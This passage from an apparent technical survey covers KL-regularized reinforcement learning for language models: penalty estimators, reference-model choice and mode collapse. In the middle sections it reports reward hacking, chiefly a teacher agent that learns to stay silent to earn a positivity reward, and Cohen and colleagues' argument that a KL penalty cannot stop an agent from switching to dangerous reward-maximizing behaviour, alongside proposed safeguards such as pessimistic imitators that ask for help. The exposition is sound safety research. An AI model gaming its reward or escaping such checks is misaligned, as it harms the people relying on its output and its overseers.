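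K3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of a KL divergence with the reference model first, calculated token by token. This changes the target. For an answer of one token, the optimum is

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward no longer appears in an exponential. If the reference model succeeds 5% of the time, a β of 0.19 now gives a success rate of 82% instead of 90%. At β = 0.05, it is 95%, when the tilted distribution would almost never fail. Dymetman describes GRPO as optimizing precisely the KL-regularized objective, but the usual implementation doesn't, so the formula for choosing β doesn't carry over to it.

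Shah and colleagues also compared the performance of the two stable versions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, then testing them on math and college science questions. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% in math and 19% in science for Qwen, and 16% in math and 4% in science for Llama. Some of this advantage may come from a difference in penalty strength, since the same β means different things in the two versions. The results still favor K1 in the reward, which at least optimizes the intended objective.

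### Dropping the penalty

Whether practitioners use a KL penalty in 2026 depends on the kind of reward. The penalty is still standard in RLHF, and Lambert reports that alternatives often appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. For reasoning models with verifiable rewards, Dymetman writes that standard GRPO includes a penalty but that some recent work argues for dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

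The argument has some support. An automatic check is usually harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less reason to stay close to the reference. Smaller values of β also led to higher scores in Shah and colleagues' ordinary training runs with the two stable versions.

Removing the penalty is different from making it very small. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers. When β is exactly zero, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, even one that has memorized a single answer to each prompt.

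Where training starts and how it proceeds then determine which of these models it finds. Lambert describes evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to find solutions close to the original model, even without a penalty. In one study Lambert discusses, KL divergence from the original model accounted for 96% of the variation in how much models forgot earlier tasks. Dropping the penalty may therefore be safer than the objective alone suggests, at least in training runs of ordinary length.

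A tiny penalty can still stabilize training. Shah and colleagues used β = 0.005 in asynchronous training, where some answers come from older versions of the model. According to Dymetman's formula, this β raises the log-odds of success by 200, enough to turn one success in 10⁸⁰ attempts into near-certain success, so the penalty puts practically no limit on the target. But training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, so the benefit must have come from the penalty's effect on the path of training.

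## Choice of the reference model

In the inference view, the reference model is the prior and the tilted distribution is the posterior, so faults in the prior carry over to the posterior. An accurate reward and a sensible β can't fully make up for a reference model that gives good answers almost no probability, or bad answers too much. Developers usually choose a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They can also leave the reference model out, which amounts to choosing a prior that gives every text the same probability.

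### A uniform prior

Suppose the reference model gives each of N possible texts the same probability. Then

KL(π‖uniform) = log N − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y)

Here H is the model's entropy. Since log N is constant, penalizing this divergence is the same as adding β · H(π) to the reward. This is maximum-entropy control, and its optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/β).

Xiao and colleagues got gibberish from this objective, and a rough count shows why the reward alone could hardly prevent it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. If 10²⁰ of them make sense, nonsense gets more total probability than sensible text unless its reward is lower by at least β · log(10⁷⁴), which is 170 at β = 1 and 8.5 at β = 0.05. Training a reward model on comparisons of readable answers gives it no incentive to penalize nonsense that heavily.

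In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün tried the uniform prior in online training, where the model learns from answers it writes during training. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using an entropy bonus scaled by answer length. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, and the starting model won 30–35% of the comparisons. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each training step.

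| Parameters | Learning rate | Regularizer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus | Over-optimized at every bonus size |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus | Won 50–55% in the stable runs |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁷ | None | Won about 50% |
| 2.8 billion | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Entropy bonus | No run beat the starting model |
| 2.8 billion | 10⁻⁶ | KL penalty | Strong results |

The bonus helped little, since training with no regularizer worked almost as well at the low learning rate. Entropy rose in the over-optimized runs and fell in the successful ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the bonus makes over-optimization worse, but over-optimization could instead have raised the entropy, because a model that is breaking down may write more random text anyway.

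The KL divergence from the starting model grew very slowly after the initial improvement with a well-tuned KL penalty, but kept growing almost linearly with the entropy bonus. Limiting the size of each update more strictly, by cutting PPO's clipping parameter from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, did not prevent over-optimization. Penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it kept the smaller model stable even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but the larger one either barely learned or over-optimized.

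The same objective can work offline, on a fixed set of comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün show that simple preference optimization (SimPO), a popular method without a reference model, follows from the maximum-entropy optimum in the way that DPO follows from the tilted distribution. Its loss is

−log σ( (β/|y₁|) · log π(y₁) − (β/|y₂|) · log π(y₂) − γ )

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens and γ is a fixed margin by which the preferred answer should win. Offline training never asks the reward model to score the model's latest output, and the answers in the dataset are all readable. The margin may also do part of the reference model's job. DPO's loss contains the term β · log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)], which acts as a margin that differs from pair to pair. In a DPO run, Çağatan and Akgün found that the underlying log-ratios stayed within a narrow range, so a constant might be an adequate substitute.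 However, they plotted averages over batches, which vary less than individual pairs do.

Offline training isn't immune either. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO, SimPO over-optimized at every margin they tried, and larger margins made it worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it did well. (They also report that they could not reproduce Huang and colleagues' finding that the χ² penalty holds up over several passes through the data.)

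The uniform prior causes milder problems in supervised fine-tuning. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) added an entropy bonus while training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions to math problems. Large bonuses pushed some token predictions close to uniform and destabilized training. With a moderate bonus, average accuracy changed from 48.5% to 48.1% in math and from 51.3% to 50.4% on other subjects. Their alternative pulls the model toward a flattened version of its own predictions that ranks tokens in the same order, and it raised the averages to 51.0% and 54.2%. A flatter prior can therefore help if it still separates plausible tokens from implausible ones.

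### A reference policy that is too certain

Robotics researchers often learn a reference policy from expert demonstrations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the variance of such a policy's actions can become lowest in states far from the demonstrations, and that the KL penalty then disrupts training.

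Their policies draw continuous actions, such as the movements of a joint, from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the state. If the reference policy has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the new policy has mean μ and variance σ², then

KL(π‖π₀) = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the two policies have equal variance and their means differ by 0.3. The divergence is 4.5 when the variance is 0.01 and 45 when it is 0.001. The gradient of the penalty contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀², which also grows tenfold. The divergence and this term both tend to infinity as the reference policy's variance approaches zero.

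The variance shrinks because maximum-likelihood training fits the reference policy's mean and variance to the expert's actions only in the states the expert visited, and doesn't constrain the variance elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues observed that the variance in other states kept falling during training. In those states, the KL penalty then pulls the new policy strongly toward actions that are little better than guesses.

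To isolate the effect of variance, they gave every reference policy the same mean, which achieves 60% of the best performance, and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. Lower variances produced larger KL terms and gradients, less stable training and lower returns. At still lower variances, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not solve the problem. A good reference policy has to become less certain away from its data, and a minimum only limits how certain it can get. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse either. Rudner and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. In a simulated task where a robotic hand opens a door, they kept the reference policy's mean fixed and changed only the source of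 its variance. The success rate was nearly 100% with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with neural networks. Their full method reached 90% success within 100,000 steps, a quarter as many as the previous best method needed.

The time needed to evaluate a Gaussian process grows with the square of the number of training examples. With 15,000 examples, training already took almost four times as long as with a neural network. This rules out the same remedy for a language model trained on billions of tokens.

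### Are fine-tuned language models in the same position?

Language models sample from a finite list of tokens, so they have no separate variance parameter that could collapse. The closest equivalent is a reference model that puts nearly all its probability on one token, but the KL penalty for overriding it is much smaller than for a normal distribution with collapsed variance. If the reference model gives a token probability p, a policy that always picks that token has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the reference. Making p ten times smaller adds 2.3 to the divergence, whereas making a normal distribution's variance ten times smaller can multiply it by ten. At β = 0.05, the penalty for always picking a one-in-a-million token is only 0.69 units of reward.

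There is also evidence that neural networks with discrete outputs tend to become less certain on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift toward a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B. The model was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, some of which required knowledge it didn't have. When the correct answers to these unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached an even spread. When half were B and half were C, its predictions approached the same split. In a test with short written answers, labeling the unfamiliar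 questions "I don't know" taught the model to give that response to other unfamiliar questions.

A reference model of this kind is only as uncertain as its fine-tuning data make it. If nearly all unfamiliar examples have the same response, the model becomes confident in that response, and the KL penalty makes a better one harder to learn. Kang and colleagues also studied short answers to questions much like the training questions, so their results don't show what happens partway through a long answer of an unusual kind. Evidence on overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning is mixed. *Learning While Staying Curious* describes a rapid collapse in entropy during this stage, but its results table shows average token entropy rising from 0.15 to 0.31.

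A KL penalty can do harm even where the reference model is appropriately uncertain. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small language model to add numbers of up to seven digits step by step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model tended to treat the longer number as if it were shorter. The model was less certain about these tokens than about the rest, but the ordinary KL penalty pulled it toward the reference model just as strongly on them, and the probability of the right token often fell back to its initial level.

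They therefore multiplied the penalty on each token by a power of the reference model's certainty, defined as

certainty = (maximum entropy − entropy) / maximum entropy

The model then learned the longer additions much better and kept its correct choices. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy keeps the full penalty wherever the reference model is confidently wrong. They suggest that a better measure would average over many models consistent with the pretraining data, but a developer usually has only one. Their evidence comes from one arithmetic task and a model with 85 million parameters.

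Language models probably don't suffer the severe form of the collapse that Rudner and colleagues found, but they do have the milder problem that the penalty discourages the fine-tuned model from correcting the reference model's mistakes.

### Weak and capable base models

How much that milder problem matters depends on how good the reference model is. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study this with a small transformer that has to find a path between two points in a network of 100. They prove that training with a KL penalty settles where each next step either has zero probability or follows the tilted distribution. Here the reference is the base model, and the reward is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path.

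Suppose β = 0.25, and that chance is 1 for valid steps and 0 for all others. If the base model gives the only valid step a probability of 0.1%, training raises it to 5%. If a better base model gives two valid steps probabilities of 30% and 20%, training raises their total to 98% and keeps both in use. The penalty therefore hinders learning when the base model is weak, but preserves diversity with little loss of accuracy when the base model is capable. The researchers suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagree about whether the penalty helps.

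Their experiments support the trade-off but don't test the role of the base model directly, because all runs started from the same one. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but kept only one path for each. Stronger penalties preserved more paths and lowered accuracy.

### A prior that is rightly uncertain

A reference model can be exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants and still be a poor safeguard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider an agent whose reward is imperfect, so that a policy with nearly the maximum reward is likely to be dangerous. The developer keeps the agent close to a Bayesian imitator, a model that has watched trusted people act and predicts what they would do next. The argument that this fails has four premises:

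1. In a new situation, the imitator can't rule out actions that the trusted people would never take, so it gives them some probability.
2. Reinforcement learning can find these actions and make them common.
3. Policies that nearly maximize reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A Bayesian imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

Under the first two premises alone, the KL penalty can fail to keep the new policy close to the trusted people. Suppose the trusted people never take some harmful action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the trusted people from the imitator is only 0.01. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the trusted people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. Training an imitator makes the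 first of these divergences small and the KL penalty limits the second, but neither limits the third.

The other two premises show how small the KL penalty for the worst behavior might be. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that treats every program as a hypothesis and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Any program that predicts the trusted people can be extended with an instruction to search for a policy with nearly the maximum reward, and follow it, once some event E has happened. The extended program is Δ bits longer because it must also describe E, the reward and the search.

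The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data seen before then cannot change their relative weights. When E first occurs, the altered programs together still hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the posterior. A policy that starts maximizing reward at that moment therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ · log 2.

The agent incurs this penalty only once. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the divergence is at most about 693 nats, however long the agent goes on collecting reward. At β = 0.1, the total penalty is at most about 69 units of reward.

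More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, so E takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Bounding the reward removes the problem of heavy-tailed errors but doesn't help here, since the theorem already assumes a total reward between 0 and 1. (With rewards on that scale, the agent would make the switch only if the developer used a very small β or a fixed KL budget.) Nor is KL divergence a particularly bad measure of distance. With a limit on total variation distance, which is based on absolute differences in probability, only reward-maximizing actions would become more probable, even if the imitation were perfect.

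The biggest gap between the theory and practice is that Solomonoff induction ignores how long a program takes to run. "Search for the best policy" is a short instruction, but a real language model can't give much probability to the specific moves of an excellent planner unless it can roughly work out what those moves are. Cohen and colleagues accept that their imitator is unrealistic, but argue that if extremely careful and open-minded reasoning fails in this way, developers should expect trouble as real models become more careful and open-minded.

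### The silent teacher

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model not fine-tuned for chat. In a simulated conversation of 256 tokens, the agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote a student's. The agent earned more reward when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, measured relative to Mixtral's predictions of the teacher's lines.

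With a KL budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used much of the budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent used little more. With a budget of 10, the agent could not stay silent throughout, but it still used nearly all of the budget to move toward silence. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's teaching to the budget-20 agent's 88.7% of the time and to the budget-10 agent's 84.7% of the time.

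Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had empty replies at least as often, although the KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total instead of the average per token.

The KL penalty for silence becomes small because Mixtral treats the teacher's earlier silence as evidence about the kind of conversation it is predicting. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, except that here reinforcement learning exploits the effect.

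Making a one-in-22,000 behavior certain takes a KL divergence of roughly 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but Mixtral learned from all kinds of documents, and repetitive or broken transcripts may be more common among those than among real lessons. The experiment supports the premises that simple behavior requires little divergence and is easy to amplify. It doesn't test the third premise, because silence's simplicity doesn't come from its high reward.

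### Imitation that asks for help

The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the models of the trusted people that are still reasonably probable given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If one remaining model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator assigns them 0.6 and 0.1. These sum to 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks a person for help.

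If the true model of the trusted people is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. For any policy π, then,

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖trusted people)

and a limit on the left side also limits the right side. If the trusted people would never take some action, a policy with a finite divergence will never take it either. The developer can make it as likely as desired that the true model stays in the set, by keeping more models and accepting more requests for help.

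An earlier theorem shows that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help is finite. Requests for help therefore become rarer, though possibly slowly. For instance, the theorem would allow about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model trained this way. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them assigns. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Reward models in an ensemble can share errors, which gives some reason for that caution.

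The method may also limit what an agent can achieve. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do something a person couldn't. An example from the discussion is a cure for malaria, which someone can reasonably reward even if the steps toward it look nothing like what that person would have done. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

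*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the imitator and makes the agent pessimistic about reward instead. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as some large negative number. After a long run of high rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A trusted mentor chooses the next action whenever the agent's predicted reward, suitably averaged over time, falls to −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

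Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, in the long run, the agent does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that its own optimization won't trigger a sufficiently simple new event before a mentor has done so. Unlike the pessimistic imitator, this agent doesn't have to stay close to what its mentors would do, and it still needs them less and less often. But its prior also ranges over all programs, so it is no easier to compute. Ebtekar and Cohen leave practical approximations to future work.

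## Loss of diversity in the model's answers

The reference model also supplies variety, which fine-tuning often reduces. A model that gave many different good answers to a prompt before fine-tuning may give nearly the same one every time afterward. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of high-probability answers.

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model's answers less diverse because the target distribution is itself narrow, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model. In other cases, the target is broad and training misses it. The target is often extremely narrow when rewards are graded and β is small. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the target keeps the reference model's variety among correct answers, so any loss of that variety comes from training.

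### Collapse under reward alone

If training maximizes only expected reward, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer or, if several tie, any mixture of them. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) rewarded a language model for any text that contained the word "Paris". The model learned to repeat the word as often as possible, which earned no extra reward but made the word more certain to appear at least once.

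Korbak and colleagues present the KL penalty as the solution to this collapse, but the optimum can still give some answers negligible probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". But in the three-answer example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the best answer 99.99% of the time and the worst about once in 80 million attempts.

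### When the target itself is narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines the target two answers at a time. As with preference collapse, the target odds between them are the reference odds times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

Suppose first that the reference model gives both answers the same probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Reward model scores for equally good answers often differ by more than that, so the target distribution may put nearly all its probability on whichever answer the reward model overrates.

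When two answers have equal rewards, as any two correct answers do under a verifiable reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the target as in the reference model. If the reference model favors one correct answer by 100 to 1, so does the target at every β. Weakening the penalty or improving exploration therefore can't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the other.

If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, exactly one value of β makes the two answers equally probable. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and the rare one a reward of 1, and the common one is about 6.7 times as probable under the reference model. The two are equally probable under the target at β = 0.13. At β = 0.5 the common answer is 4 times as probable as the rare one, and at β = 0.01 the rare one is about 10 billion times as probable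 as the common one. With many good answers, no single β makes them all equally probable.

These results depend on a demanding definition of diversity, which requires every high-reward answer to have a high probability. If the reference model favors one of two correct answers by 100 to 1 and the target keeps that ratio, the target doesn't meet the definition, even though fine-tuning hasn't removed any variety. Unequal rewards are a more serious problem, because their effect is exponential and can remove variety that the reference model had.

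### Raising the reward of rare good answers

Since the target follows from the reward, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), calls an answer good if its reward reaches a threshold. It picks the good answer z that the reference model finds most probable and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · log [π₀(z)/π₀(y)]

Other rewards stay the same. In the tilted distribution, the bonus cancels the reference model's preference among good answers, so they all become equally probable. For example, if two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005 and each has a reward of 1, the rare one's reward rises to 1.46 at β = 0.1. In practice, MARA compares only the answers in the current batch, so a rare answer can receive the bonus only when the model produces it.

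The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B to write 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With ordinary training, all runs but one collapsed to a single answer. Many of the MARA runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often, with similar accuracy. Most, but not all, of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model favored. The target can't explain a run that settles on 2, since equal rewards never reverse the reference model's preference, so some of the collapse must have come from training.

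Gains on realistic tasks were smaller. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B after training on chat prompts. RLOO is a standard reinforcement learning method. The rewards shown come from a second reward model that was not used in training.

| Model | Reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
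| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, KL with reference first | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the last row clearly differs from the others. By one measure, every trained model gave less varied answers than the original. In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than a strong baseline, depending on the task and the threshold.

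MARA also removes some of the protection that the reference model provides. If a reward model scores nonsense above the threshold, MARA raises that text's target probability to match the best answer's, however improbable the text was under the reference model. Long answers get large bonuses too, because they are less probable. Giving all good texts equal probability brings back part of the problem with a uniform prior, so MARA seems best suited to tasks with short answers and a reliable way to check them.

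### Reverse and forward KL

When a model can't represent its target, the choice of divergence determines which approximation it learns. Fine-tuning minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π‖π⋆), which averages over the model's own answers. It therefore heavily penalizes the model for giving answers that the target makes improbable, but hardly penalizes it for leaving out good ones. The forward KL, KL(π⋆‖π), averages over the target's answers and heavily penalizes omissions.

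Suppose answers have two tokens, each A or B. The target gives AA and BB probability 0.49 each, and AB and BA 0.01 each. The model is too limited to make the second token depend on the first.

| | AA | BB | AB or BA | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model by reverse KL | 0.95 | 0.0006 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 2.92 |
| Best model by forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

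Minimizing reverse KL drops one of the two good answers. A model that mostly writes BB would do equally well. Minimizing forward KL keeps both, but half of the model's output is wrong. Reverse KL suits someone who will read one answer, while forward KL suits someone who can generate many and check them.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if the model is flexible enough to represent the target, forward and reverse KL are both minimized there, so the choice between them doesn't change the optimum. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in attributing collapse in reinforcement learning to reverse KL in general. GX-Chen and colleagues also warn against confusing the divergence used to approximate a target with the one used as a penalty. Penalizing KL(π₀‖π) instead of KL(π‖π₀) changes the target but doesn't turn training into forward-KL approximation.

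A real language model chooses each token based on all earlier ones, so it could easily learn the target in this example. Other targets are harder to learn. To match the filtered model exactly, a model would have to compute at every token how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer, which for a difficult puzzle can mean solving it before writing the first word. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered model. Those proofs concern exact matches, and nobody has measured how far large models fall short on ordinary tasks.

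### Why a small β can favor a few correct answers

For rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as β shrinks. Dymetman shows that a model unable to match the tilted distribution as β shrinks may end up with a quite different distribution. The smallest example has five answers, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct, so the filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The table compares the filtered model with three other policies by their KL-regularized objective J, which is the success rate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

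| Policy | Success rate | KL divergence | J, β = 0.1 | J, β = 0.05 | J, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Filtered model's proportions, with 7% errors | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Third answer 88% of the time, with 2% errors | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Always the first answer | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The filtered model scores highest in every column. If the language model can't represent it, the best of the other three policies depends on β. The varied policy is best at β = 0.1, the policy that mostly gives the third answer is best at β = 0.05, and the single answer is best at β = 0.01. When β is small, a few percentage points of accuracy outweigh any amount of variety. Memorizing one correct answer is also much easier for a language model than keeping all the correct answers in proportion.

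Dymetman tested this on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model was correct about 35% of the time. The trained model was a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the third token couldn't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the sequences 000, 111 and 222, which are correct and only require repeating the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. In both cases, the other six correct sequences, which make up about 49% of the filtered model's probability, almost disappeared.

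The bigram model closest to the filtered model by forward KL keeps much more variety but is right only 39% of the time. The concentration at β = 0.2 therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for a limited model. The further collapse to 000 does not, because a bigram model can divide its probability among all three repeated sequences and still always be right. Dividing it in the base model's proportions would give a lower KL divergence and so a higher J, but the optimizer did not find this solution. Dymetman found a related problem in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly. Training it directly at a small β still led to collapse, but starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

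Dymetman's account is compatible with that of GX-Chen and colleagues, because they use the same formula for the target but judge it by different standards. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a target collapsed if it favors one correct answer over another by 100 to 1. Dymetman would say that this target preserves information from the reference model, and that collapse begins when training makes the ratio more extreme. A developer who thinks the reference model's proportions are arbitrary therefore needs a new target, while one who wants to keep them needs better training.

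### Drift during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how training can exaggerate a ratio even when the model has no limits. For a model with one adjustable score per answer, following the gradient of the expected reward changes the ratio between answers i and j at the rate

d/dt log (pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

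where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, its reward minus the average reward. If both answers are correct, their advantages are equal, and the more probable one grows faster simply because the model samples it more often.

Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer starts with 0.7. The filtered model would keep the 2 to 1 ratio between the correct answers. If the model is instead trained by following the gradient, the ratio reaches 14 to 1 by the time the model is right 99% of the time, and 43 to 1 at 99.9%. The ratio changes more slowly as errors become rare, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero.

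Sinha and colleagues also show that training can favor an outcome because it is easy to reach. In a small grid world, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, and both goals had the same reward. Under ordinary training, the policy reached both goals early on but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with more paths. Training a language model could similarly favor conclusions that can be derived in many ways.

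Collapse is inevitable when fine-tuning maximizes expected reward alone. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the original model's ratio of probabilities between equally rewarded answers, so the penalty pulls the model back toward that ratio when training drifts away from it. The pull is proportional to the penalty's coefficient, β, and at the small values common in practice it may be too weak to matter before training ends.

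Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, find that noise also causes drift. If two equally good answers each have a probability of 0.5, a random error in an update might change the split to 0.6 and 0.4, or to 0.4 and 0.6. Either way, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67. They prove that, under certain conditions on the shape of the entropy function, such errors lower entropy on average even if they favor no answer. When they rewarded every answer equally, whether right or wrong, entropy fell during training. It also fell in the long run when they penalized every answer equally, although individual updates often raised it. Subtracting an average from the rewards, as GRPO does, reduced the noise and slowed the decline.

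### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers often measure loss of diversity with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time before training, and afterward always solves the first and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but its pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised pass@1 while pass@k for large k fell, sometimes below the base model's. The target can't cause a drop below the base model, because with rewards of 0 and 1, tilting raises the success rate on every prompt and so also raises the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. If pass@k falls below the base model's on the training problems, training has missed its target. On new problems, poor generalization could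 also explain the drop.

Pass@k doesn't directly measure variety, though. A model that repeats the same correct solution every time it attempts a given problem has a perfect pass@k. The score falls when the model always uses an approach that works on only some problems.

Entropy can mislead in the opposite direction. Huang, Yan and colleagues split a model's entropy into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H(correct answers) + (1 − ρ) · H(wrong answers)

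where ρ is the success rate and h(ρ), the entropy of being right or wrong, is at most 0.69. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the two entropies are 40 and 10. Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% then lowers total entropy from 34.5 to 16.5, even if the correct answers stay exactly as varied as before. A fall in entropy during training is therefore weak evidence of harmful collapse unless the researchers measure it among correct answers alone.

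### Aiming at the filtered model

The filtered model can't be the target from the start with reverse KL, because it gives wrong answers a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite for any model that ever makes a mistake. The forward KL to the filtered model stays finite, and rejection sampling already minimizes it by training on a reference model's correct answers.

Dymetman is also a coauthor of *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026), which covers the range between the two with the α-divergence:

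[1 − Σ π(y)^α · p(y)^(1 − α)] / [α · (1 − α)]

Here p is the filtered model. The formula approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. In the five-answer example, the policy that gives the answers in the right proportions but makes errors 7% of the time has a divergence of 0.14 at α = 0.5, compared with 2.2 for always giving the first answer. At α = 0.99 the varied policy has the higher divergence, 7.0 compared with 1.6 for the single answer. By choosing α, the developer therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for variety.

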